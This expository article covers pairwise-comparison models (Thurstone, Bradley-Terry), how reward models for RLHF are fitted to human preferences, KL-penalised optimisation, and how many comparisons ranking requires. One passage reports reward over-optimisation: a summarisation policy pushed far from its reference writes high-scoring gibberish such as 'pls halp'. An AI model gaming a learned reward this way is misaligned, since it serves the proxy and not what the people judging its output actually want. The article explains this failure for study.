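# Learning from pairwise comparisons as a guide for optimisation: how many human comparisons are enough

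## From human comparisons to an optimised system

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two things is better, heavier or more to someone's taste. Psychologists have used such judgements for measurement since 1927, when L. L. Thurstone showed how to place items on a scale using only people's choices between pairs. Ernst Zermelo worked out a method for ranking chess players from incomplete tournaments in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published an equivalent one in 1952. All of these methods give each item a hidden score, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more reliably people choose the higher-scoring item.

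Often the scores are the end product, such as a ranking of chess players or a scale of attitudes. Builders of AI systems instead give the scores to an optimiser, a procedure that searches for outputs that score highly. Mistakes then matter more, because a ranking with one item badly out of place is still mostly right, but an optimiser looking for the highest score may choose that very item.

### Why people compare instead of rating

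People use rating scales differently. If critics rate items from 1 to 5 instead of comparing them, one may give a 3 to an item that another would give a 4. Averaging their ratings then mixes differences between the items with differences between the critics.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured how much this matters by having the same experts both compare and rate the same paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five dimensions such as brush technique and composition. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and computed Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings that runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and dimension. The experts had made far more comparisons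 than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), which could by itself have made the rankings more consistent, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

A smaller study gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to judge how well captions fitted images. Two participants picked the same winner 95% of the time when the captions belonged to different images, and 90% of the time when both described one image. The orderings implied by their ratings matched 85% of the time. However, each task had only ten questions, and many of the pairs behind the 95% figure were far apart in quality, which makes agreement easy. Comparing was only slightly faster than rating, at about 9.5 seconds per answer against 10.2, because a person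 who compares has twice as much to read. For judging art, Minni and colleagues cite a much larger difference, 10 seconds for a comparison against 27 for a rating.

Comparisons put items in order, but the resulting scores have arbitrary units and no fixed zero, so the best painting in a set might be a masterpiece or merely the least bad. Zhao and colleagues anchored their scale with the paintings whose ratings their experts agreed on. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for asking people how much better the winner is, expressed as a willingness to pay. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer per answer, and training on the amounts gave a mean squared error 56% smaller than training on choices alone. A simple comparison is therefore probably not the most informative question to ask, but it is quick, people tend to agree on the answer, and most of the theory and most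 of the experiments on reward models assume it.

### From comparisons to a policy

The best-known use of comparisons today is in training language models, which generate text. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a model to them, then optimise the language model against that fitted model. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process in which developers also train on worked examples and on tasks whose answers a program can check. They rely on comparisons for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

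*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear early case. To summarise Reddit posts, the researchers started with a language model that they had trained to imitate summaries written by people. A system that produces outputs is called a *policy*, and the policy from which optimisation starts is the *reference policy*. For each prompt $x$ (here, a post), a policy gives every possible output $y$ a probability, $\pi(y\mid x)$. The reference policy's probabilities are written $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

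Hired judges then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. They cover only a tiny share of the summaries a language model could write, so the team needed a way to score the rest. It used a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single score. Training adjusts the network until the difference between two summaries' scores predicts the odds that a judge will choose one over the other.

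Finally, the team optimised the policy to produce summaries that scored highly. Judges preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

The *learned reward* is the number that the reward model returns. The *true reward* is what the judges would prefer if someone could ask them about every output. The optimiser has access only to the learned reward.

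### How far the policy has moved

To say how hard an optimiser has pushed, researchers usually measure how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To calculate the divergence, we draw outputs from the new policy, work out how many times likelier each one is than under the reference policy, take the natural logarithm of each ratio, and average the results. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. If the new policy produces only the best thousandth of the reference policy's outputs, in the same relative proportions, each of those outputs becomes a thousand times likelier. The divergence is then log 1,000, or about 6.9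 nats, so even a few nats represent a lot of selection.

### Best-of-N

The simplest optimiser draws N outputs from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It does not change the policy's network.

Its KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Line up everything the reference policy might write in order of learned reward, and let $u$ be an output's position in that line, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its density is 1. The best of N draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which piles up near the top. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is $\log N+(N-1)\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ for the best of N draws is $-1/N$. That gives

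$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the original policy is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reached only about 10 nats with N = 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Once N is large, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws, so best-of-N needs a great many samples even for moderate optimisation.

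*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most double the better output's probability, by producing it every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula fails because the draws often include the same output more than once. Repeats are rare, and the formula is nearly exact, when every output is so improbable that N² times the probability of the most likely one is far below 1. Long free-form answers will often meet this condition, unlike yes-or-no answers, which never do.

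### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This repeats many times over, and nothing in the loop stops the policy from drifting a long way from where it began. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the learned reward $r$ of each output, in proportion to how much likelier that output had become. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the quantity to maximise is

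$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They gave two purposes for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model met in training.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

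where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice of $\pi$ is the one that makes the divergence zero, namely $\pi^*$ itself.

Suppose the reference policy gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, with learned rewards of 0 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the ideal policy gives the good answer 45% of the time. Halving the penalty raises this to 86%. If the reference policy never gave the good answer, the ideal policy wouldn't either, however large the reward. As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out, this kind of optimisation reweights responses that the original model already supports. Real training only approximates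 the ideal policy.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the outputs and to make them worse. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different optimisers. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL divergence works well for comparisons within a single method.

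### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A learned reward is a measure, and the optimiser makes it a target. The resulting failure is over-optimisation, which people sometimes confuse with overfitting.

Overfitting happens while the reward model is learning from the comparisons, before any optimisation begins. For example, a reward model might be trained on only twenty comparisons of summaries, in which the winner always happens to be the one that mentions a day of the week. A flexible network can get all twenty right by rewarding days of the week, and then do no better than chance on the next twenty. A simple way to detect this is to test the reward model on comparisons held back from training.

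Over-optimisation comes later, when further optimisation keeps raising the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced an example by pushing one summarisation policy to a KL divergence of about 250 nats. One of the posts it summarised was by a 28-year-old from San Jose who wrote that he would like to learn gymnastics. The summary included the phrase "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???", followed by swearing. Summaries of quite different posts had the same style, and several ended in "pls halp".

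A reward model can be free of overfitting, in the sense that it predicts new choices as well as old ones, and still give high scores to gibberish that no judge has ever seen. A test on held-back comparisons of ordinary summaries can miss this failure, because ordinary summaries do not contain such gibberish. The literature sometimes calls this failure overfitting too. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, write in the caption to their graph of the decline that the optimisation "eventually overfits".

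### Two meanings of "enough"

Someone who only wants the scores has enough comparisons when the estimates are close to the true scores or predict new choices well, but someone who wants to optimise needs enough for the optimiser's chosen output to be truly better than what the reference policy would have produced. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) make the same distinction in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They write that earlier theory bounds how accurately the reward can be estimated from a given number of comparisons, whereas they study how much true gain that number can support under a fixed KL budget, regardless of the method used to fit the reward.

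The two requirements can differ widely. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and co-workers in which a policy trained on fitted scores can fail even though those scores converge on the true ones. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that even unlimited noiseless comparisons can leave the optimised model significantly worse than it could have been. But someone who needs only one good output doesn't need to know exactly how the bad ones rank, and may need far fewer comparisons than a full set of scores would take.

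## The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models

Learning scores from comparisons requires a rule that connects the scores to people's choices. Judges are inconsistent, especially when two items are close, and both the Thurstone model and the Bradley-Terry model use this inconsistency to measure how far apart the items are. If people always picked the higher-scoring item, a thousand comparisons of one pair would all give the same answer, whether the gap was narrow or wide.

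### Thurstone's noisy impressions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered what happens when someone compares, say, two specimens of handwriting. Each specimen makes an impression of quality, and the impression varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. The judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The typical value is the item's score $s_i$, and the impression is $s_i+X_i$, where $X_i$ is random noise. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is then

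$$P(i\succ j)=P(s_i+X_i>s_j+X_j)=P(X_j-X_i<s_i-s_j).$$

Everything else depends on the shape of the noise, and Thurstone chose the normal distribution. He set out five versions of his law. The simplest, Case V, gives every item the same amount of noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so

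$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This is the Thurstone model. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse work, and he suggested that others try triangular and other shapes of noise to see whether they fitted better.

### The same idea from chess

Zermelo's method for ranking chess players uses a very similar model, but involves no psychology. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* explains that Zermelo gave each player a positive strength $u$ and simply asserted that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$. A player with twice the opponent's strength therefore wins two games in three. Bradley and Terry did not cite Zermelo when they published the same formula, and may not have known of his paper. Arpad Elo later based a chess rating system on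 the formula, and the World Chess Federation still uses that system.

*Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to compare items by the logarithms of their strengths, which lie on a linear scale. With $s_i=\ln u_i$, the formula becomes

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and the function on the right is the logistic function. Each extra point of score difference multiplies the odds of winning by $e$, or about 2.7. One point of score difference equals about 174 rating points on Elo's scale.

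### Why Gumbel noise gives the Bradley-Terry model

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from his Choice Axiom, which implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. Luce then asked what noise distribution would make Thurstone's theory agree with the axiom. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley with the answer, now called the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

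The proof becomes short once we write the noise as $X_i=-\ln Y_i$, where $Y_i$ is the waiting time for an event that happens at random, on average once per unit of time. Then

$$s_i+X_i>s_j+X_j\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{Y_i}{u_i}<\frac{Y_j}{u_j}.$$

Dividing a waiting time by $u_i$ is the same as making the event happen $u_i$ times as often. The comparison is now a race between two alarms that go off at random, at average rates $u_i$ and $u_j$, and item $i$ wins if its alarm goes off first. The chance of that is

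$$\int_0^\infty u_i e^{-u_i t}\,e^{-u_j t}\,dt=\frac{u_i}{u_i+u_j},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Yellott also found a reason to prefer Gumbel noise. If someone is choosing among coffee, tea and milk, offering ten identical servings of each instead of one should not change the chance that they pick coffee. With Gumbel noise it doesn't, because the best of ten impressions has the same spread as a single one and is higher by $\ln 10$ for every drink. With normal noise, the best of ten varies less than a single impression, so the favourite drink would win more often. Yellott proved that only Gumbel noise passes this test. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot confirm that the noise is Gumbel, however, because some unusual kinds of noise give exactly the same probabilities for pairs and differ only when people choose among three or more things.

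### How little the two models differ

The two models use different units, so we have to rescale one before comparing them. Dividing the Bradley-Terry score difference by 1.7 gives a suitable input for $\Phi$:

| Bradley-Terry score difference | Bradley-Terry probability | Thurstone probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
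| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.98% |

The probabilities from the two models always differ by less than one percentage point, and it takes thousands of comparisons to measure a probability that finely. Yellott notes that both models fitted a large set of comparisons from 1969 very well, as did a third model with a different kind of noise.

The two models give different probabilities for rare upsets. At a score difference of 6, the weaker item wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 4,800 under Thurstone. This hardly matters for ranking ordinary items, so the choice is mostly one of convenience, and Bradley-Terry's logistic function is easier to work with.

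### Fitting the scores

To estimate the scores, we look for the ones that make the observed answers most probable. If item $w_k$ beat item $l_k$ in comparison $k$, and the answers are independent, the probability of all $n$ answers together is the product of the individual probabilities. Its logarithm is the log-likelihood:

$$\ell(s)=-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(s_{w_k}-s_{l_k})}\right).$$

The slope of $\ell$ with respect to one item's score is the number of comparisons the item won minus its expected number of wins under the model. At the maximum every slope is zero, so the best-fitting scores make each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. If every pair of items has been compared equally often, the scores rank the items in the same order as their win counts. The model is most useful when some pairs have been compared more often than others, because the scores then take account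 of the strength of each item's opponents.

Zermelo also gave a procedure for finding the maximum, which adjusts the strengths repeatedly until they settle. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out that a standard modern method for such problems is exactly equivalent to Zermelo's. The procedure is slow, and Glickman recommends treating the problem as a logistic regression, for which fast methods exist.

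Reward models use the same formula, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out. The learned reward $r(x,y)$ replaces the separate scores $s_i$, and training maximises the log-likelihood.

The scores have no fixed zero because only differences between them appear in the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Statisticians usually fix the level by making the scores add up to zero. In a reward model, the level can also differ from prompt to prompt if judges only ever compare outputs to the same prompt, so a poem with a reward of 3 need not be better than a summary with a reward of 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that this makes it hard to set a threshold for an acceptable answer. But the level doesn't affect best-of-N, which only compares outputs to one prompt, and it cancels out of the ideal policy under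 a KL penalty.

### When the best-fitting scores are infinite

If A beats B in all ten of their comparisons, the estimated score difference is infinite, because a larger difference always makes that result more probable. A need not be vastly better than B to win all ten. With a true score difference of 2.2, A has a 90% chance of winning each comparison and about a 35% chance of winning all ten.

Zermelo, and later Lester Ford in 1957, found the exact condition for keeping every score finite. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give an equivalent condition that from any item to any other, there must be a chain in which each item has beaten the next. Three comparisons can be enough for three items. If A beat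 B, B beat C and C beat A, the condition holds and all three get the same score. Without C's win, A is unbeaten and its score is infinite.

Bong and Rinaldo also proved an upper bound on the chance that the condition fails. If people compare every pair among 1,000 items once (499,500 comparisons), and the best item would beat the worst at odds of no more than 70 to 1, that chance is at most about 6%.

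Comparisons of a language model's outputs are far sparser. If each output had its own unconstrained score, any output that won its only comparison would get an infinite score, and an optimiser would treat that lucky win as overwhelming evidence of quality. A reward model partly avoids this because a comparison involving one output also affects the scores of similar outputs. Glickman describes another remedy, which is to start with a prior belief about the scores and update it with the comparisons. The estimates then stay finite even for an item that has never lost.

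### An example with three items

Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry score difference is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(7/3)=0.85$. Its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate would typically vary if we repeated the experiment, is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{10\times0.7\times0.3}}=0.69.$$

An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.2, so A's chance of beating B could plausibly be anything from 38% to 90%. Because this range includes 50%, these ten comparisons do not establish that A is better.

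Now suppose B also beats C in 7 of 10 comparisons. Nobody has compared A with C, but the Bradley-Terry model adds the two differences to get 1.69 and predicts that A wins 84% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same result: $7/3\times7/3=49/9$, and $49/58=0.84$. The Thurstone model predicts 85%. The errors also accumulate, giving the combined difference a standard error of $\sqrt2\times0.69=0.98$ and A's chance of winning a plausible range of about 45% to 97%.

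### How much information one comparison carries

The formula for the standard error comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. Write $d$ for the score difference and $p=1/(1+e^{-d})$ for the probability that the first item wins, and let $y$ be 1 if it does win and 0 if it loses. One comparison contributes $y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)$ to the log-likelihood. Since $dp/dd=p(1-p)$, the first derivative is $y-p$ and the second is $-p(1-p)$. A sharply curved peak pins down $d$ more precisely than a flat one, and statisticians call the curvature, with its sign reversed, the Fisher information. For one comparison it is

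$$I(d)=p(1-p).$$

Information from independent comparisons of the same pair adds up, and the standard error is approximately one over the square root of the total. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to bring the standard error of one score difference down to 0.1:

| Chance that the better item wins | Score difference | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
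| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.21 | 476 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 10,101 |

A comparison between evenly matched items carries about 25 times as much information as one in which the better item wins 99% of the time. Near a tie, a small change in the score difference noticeably changes how often each item wins. When one item is far ahead, it wins nearly every time whether the difference is 5 or 8, so its wins provide little evidence about the size of the difference. Thurstone warned in 1927 that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable, and his weighting formula gives 0.55 about nine times the weight of 0.99.

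This information is about the size of the gap between two items, not which one is better. When one item wins 99% of the time, a few comparisons will usually show that it is better. When it wins only 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry score difference is 0.2, and it takes about 400 comparisons to reduce the standard error to half that size. Methods that choose pairs adaptively have to balance measuring the gaps against finding the order.

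### Whether people's choices fit the models

Both models assume that each answer is independent of the others. A judge who remembers an earlier verdict and repeats it adds little information, so the true standard errors are larger than those the formula gives. Noise that affects both items in a pair does less harm. As Thurstone observed, a judge in a generous mood may think better of both specimens, but the shared shift cancels out of the difference between them.

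The basic formula also leaves out the circumstances of a comparison. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, give the example of home advantage in sport, which can bias estimates of the teams' skill. Playing white in chess gives a similar advantage, and in other comparisons the order of presentation may influence the choice. An extra term in the formula can correct for such effects.

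Both models also assume that a single scale governs every choice, which implies stochastic transitivity. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and likewise B over C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of the other two choices. The models imply the strong form, and they also predict the exact percentage for A over C from the other two percentages.

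*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes how a sensible person can break even the weak form. A dissertation adviser always holds meetings at whichever of two offered places is closer. Because she teaches in a different building each day, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to her choices, all three places get the same score, and the model predicts 50% for every pair instead of two-thirds. A group of judges who differ from one another can produce the same pattern of choices.

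The best-known evidence of intransitive preferences comes from Amos Tversky, who in 1969 asked eight people to choose repeatedly between gambles and concluded that some of their preferences ran in circles. He had picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices. A 1985 reanalysis, which Regenwetter and colleagues endorse, found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant, although a later Bayesian analysis supported Tversky's conclusion. *Risky decision making* lists three later replication attempts, none of which reproduced the pattern.

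Regenwetter and colleagues ran one of these replications with 18 students, whom they did not preselect. Each student chose between gambles from three sets of five, and faced every pair within a set 20 times. The researchers tested whether each choice could have come from some consistent ranking, even if the ranking changed from moment to moment. They ran 54 tests, one for each student and set of gambles. Only 2 showed a significant violation, both from the same student, and chance alone would produce two or three. The test was fairly sensitive, since it detected 77% of randomly generated violations in simulations.

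That is good evidence that people seldom choose in a muddled way, but much weaker evidence for the Bradley-Terry model, because the adviser's choices would also pass the test. However, cycles can be common when researchers design the options to produce them. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries in which A will probably pay more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. They found that a cycle could be the most frequent pattern of preference.

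All these experiments used gambles, and people may judge essays or summaries differently, so testing the Bradley-Terry model on the comparisons at hand is safer than assuming it holds. Makur and Singh devised a test of the whole model, including the exact percentages it predicts. When every pair has been compared, the smallest departure from the model that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, where $n$ is the number of items and $k$ is the number of comparisons per pair. With many items, a few comparisons of each pair are enough to detect a substantial misfit.

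## How many comparisons recover scores or a ranking

How many comparisons are enough depends on the goal and on whether researchers must fix the pairs in advance or can choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. Finding the ten best items, for example, usually takes fewer comparisons than ranking the whole list. Below, $n$ is the number of items and $m$ is the total number of comparisons.

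### Two items

Suppose people choose A over B with probability $p$, which is above one half. We compare the two $m$ times and declare the more frequent winner to be better. This goes wrong if B happens to win at least half the time. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, bound the chance of that with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value:

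$$P(\text{wrong})\le e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}.$$

If we are willing to accept a chance of error $\delta$, a sufficient number of comparisons is therefore

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(p-1/2)^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, this gives 150 comparisons at $p=0.6$ and 24 at $p=0.75$. These are overestimates, and an exact calculation shows that about 65 and 9 are enough. But the inequality correctly shows how the number scales. Halving the distance between $p$ and one half quadruples it, while going from 95% to 99.9% confidence only multiplies it by 2.3.

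The formula needs a value for $p$, which nobody knows beforehand. If we instead keep comparing until one item has a convincing lead, a long run gives many chances for that lead to be luck. A test that is 95% reliable at one fixed moment is therefore less reliable if we apply it after every answer.

We could rank a whole list by treating each pair separately. Ten items form 45 pairs. To be 95% sure of all of them, we can allow each pair 1/45 of the 5% chance of error. The formula gives 341 comparisons per pair at $p=0.6$, or 15,345 in all. Many of these are redundant, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, we don't need to compare A with C.

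### Sorting, with and without noise

If the answers are never wrong, ranking is the same problem as sorting. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) state in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that each answer provides at most one bit of information, so at best it halves the number of orders that remain possible. Ten items can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and 21 answers can distinguish only $2^{21}$ = 2,097,152 of them, so sorting ten items takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a method in 1959 that never needs more than 22 for ten items.

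For longer lists the minimum grows roughly as $n\log_2 n$. It is 525 for 100 items, which form 4,950 pairs.

We can make sorting work with noisy answers by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. With ten items and $p$ at least 0.6 for every pair, repeating each of the 22 questions 305 times is enough for 95% confidence in the whole ranking. That takes 6,710 comparisons, less than half as many as treating all pairs separately.

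The condition on $p$ is harder to meet than it looks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if every item beats the next one down 60% of the time, the best of ten items beats the worst at odds of 38 to 1. With 100 items, the odds are more than $10^{17}$ to 1. If the worst item on a long list still has a realistic chance of beating the best, the list must contain many near-ties, and the number of comparisons needed to rank it depends mainly on how the analyst handles them.

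### Estimating every score from pairs fixed in advance

The organisers of a survey or sports league often have to choose which pairs to compare before any results come in, and comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical. *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model* (Yan, Xu and Yang, 2011) mentions a 1972 study of 60 occupations in which respondents made only 90 of the 1,770 possible comparisons.

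Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the choice of pairs affects the accuracy of the scores. Their measure is the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error that any method of estimation can guarantee. They add up the squared errors of all the scores, and they assume a known limit on how large the scores can be. For the best designs, in both the Bradley-Terry and the Thurstone model, the total is of order

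$$\frac{n^2}{m}.$$

Averaged over $n$ items, this is a squared error of order $n/m$, so a list twice as long needs twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy per item. If the items are evenly matched and every pair meets equally often, the Fisher information of 1/4 per comparison implies an average squared error of about $2n/m$. Estimating each score with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 200 comparisons per item, or 20,000 for a list of 100.

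A poor choice of pairs can make the error much larger. To see why, draw a dot for each item and a line between any two items that people will compare. Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{n}{\lambda_2\,m},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is a property of this graph. Imagine a set of errors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ in the scores that add up to zero and whose squares add up to 1. For each comparison, take the squared difference between the errors of the two items, and average over all the comparisons. The smallest value this average can have is $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the graph's Laplacian. If $\lambda_2$ is tiny, there is some pattern of large errors that barely changes the difference between any two items that people compare, so the answers provide very little evidence against it.

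In a chain, where people compare each item only with its neighbours, such a pattern is easy to find. Let the errors rise steadily from one end to the other. Neighbouring items then have almost the same error, even though the two ends are badly out. The table compares a chain with two better designs, using 9,900 comparisons of 100 evenly matched items in each case:

| Design | Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Order of worst-case total squared error | Standard error of the difference between the two items farthest apart in the graph |
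|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph (every pair) | 4,950 | 2 | $n^2/m$ | 0.20 |
| Star (one item against all the others) | 99 | 100 | $n^2/m$ | 0.28 |
| Chain (each item against its neighbours) | 99 | 100 | between $n^3/m$ and $n^4/m$ | 1.99 |

If a link consists of 100 comparisons between two evenly matched items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.2. In the star, any two outer items are two links apart, so the error is $0.2\times\sqrt2$. In the chain, the two ends are 99 links apart, so the error is $0.2\times\sqrt{99}$, about ten times as large as in the complete graph with the same number of comparisons.

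The star design does surprisingly well given that it omits 98% of the pairs, but it depends heavily on the central item. If that item nearly always wins, the comparisons carry little information. This is also why Shah and colleagues need a limit on the scores. Bong and Rinaldo later removed that limit by weighting each line in the graph by the information gained from comparing the two items it joins.

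A safer design is an expander, a graph in which each item has only a few opponents but no large group is poorly connected to the rest. Its error has the same order as the complete graph's, but it needs only a small multiple of $n$ pairs. Choosing pairs at random works nearly as well if there are enough to reach every item. Shah and Wainwright (2015) point out in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that with fewer than about $\tfrac14 n\ln n$ random comparisons, at least $\sqrt n$ items will on average have no comparison. For example, 1,700 random comparisons among 1,000 items leave out more than 30 items on average.

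Sports leagues divide their teams into groups, with many games inside each group and few between groups. Yan and colleagues simulated a similar design with 101 items, comparing items only within their own group and with those in neighbouring groups. The strongest items were ten times as strong as the weakest. All 10,000 simulated tournaments produced finite scores when there were five groups, but 89% failed to do so when there were 21 smaller groups, which form a longer chain and involve far fewer comparisons.

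Someone who will pick a single item should care about the largest error in any one score, because a small total error can hide it. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) studies this error, including for a "barbell" of two fully compared groups joined by one pair. If every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the paper's general bound requires order $n^5\log n$ comparisons to make the largest error vanish as the number of items, $n$, grows, which is probably far more than anyone would need. The paper also gives a plan that needs only order $n^2$ comparisons. It compares each pair inside a group once and the linking pair $n$ times, fits the two groups separately, and then shifts one set of scores to agree with the link. Most of the repetitions should therefore go to a pair that is the only evidence of how two groups relate.

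### Finding the top k by counting wins

Many people who collect comparisons only want a shortlist. Shah and Wainwright analysed the simplest way to get one, which is to compare random pairs, count each item's wins and keep the $k$ items with the most.

I call $\tau_i$, the probability that item $i$ beats an item drawn at random from the list, its *win rate*.

 Under the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, win rates put the items in the same order as the scores. The difficulty of the task depends on the gap $\Delta_k=\tau_{(k)}-\tau_{(k+1)}$ between the last item that belongs on the shortlist and the first that doesn't. Counting wins finds the right shortlist with high probability after a number of comparisons of order

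$$\frac{n\log n}{\Delta_k^2}.$$

The gap is squared for the same reason as with two items. The factor $n$ appears because every item needs its own estimate, and the factor $\log n$ because a longer list makes it more likely that some item has a misleading run of luck. Shah and Wainwright also proved that when pairs are chosen at random, no method can reduce the number of comparisons needed by more than a constant factor, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

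These results are much more useful for predicting how the required number of comparisons grows than for deciding how many to collect. For 100 items and a gap of 10 percentage points, about 370,000 comparisons guarantee an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The matching lower bound shows only that fewer than about 470 comparisons are too few for reliable success.

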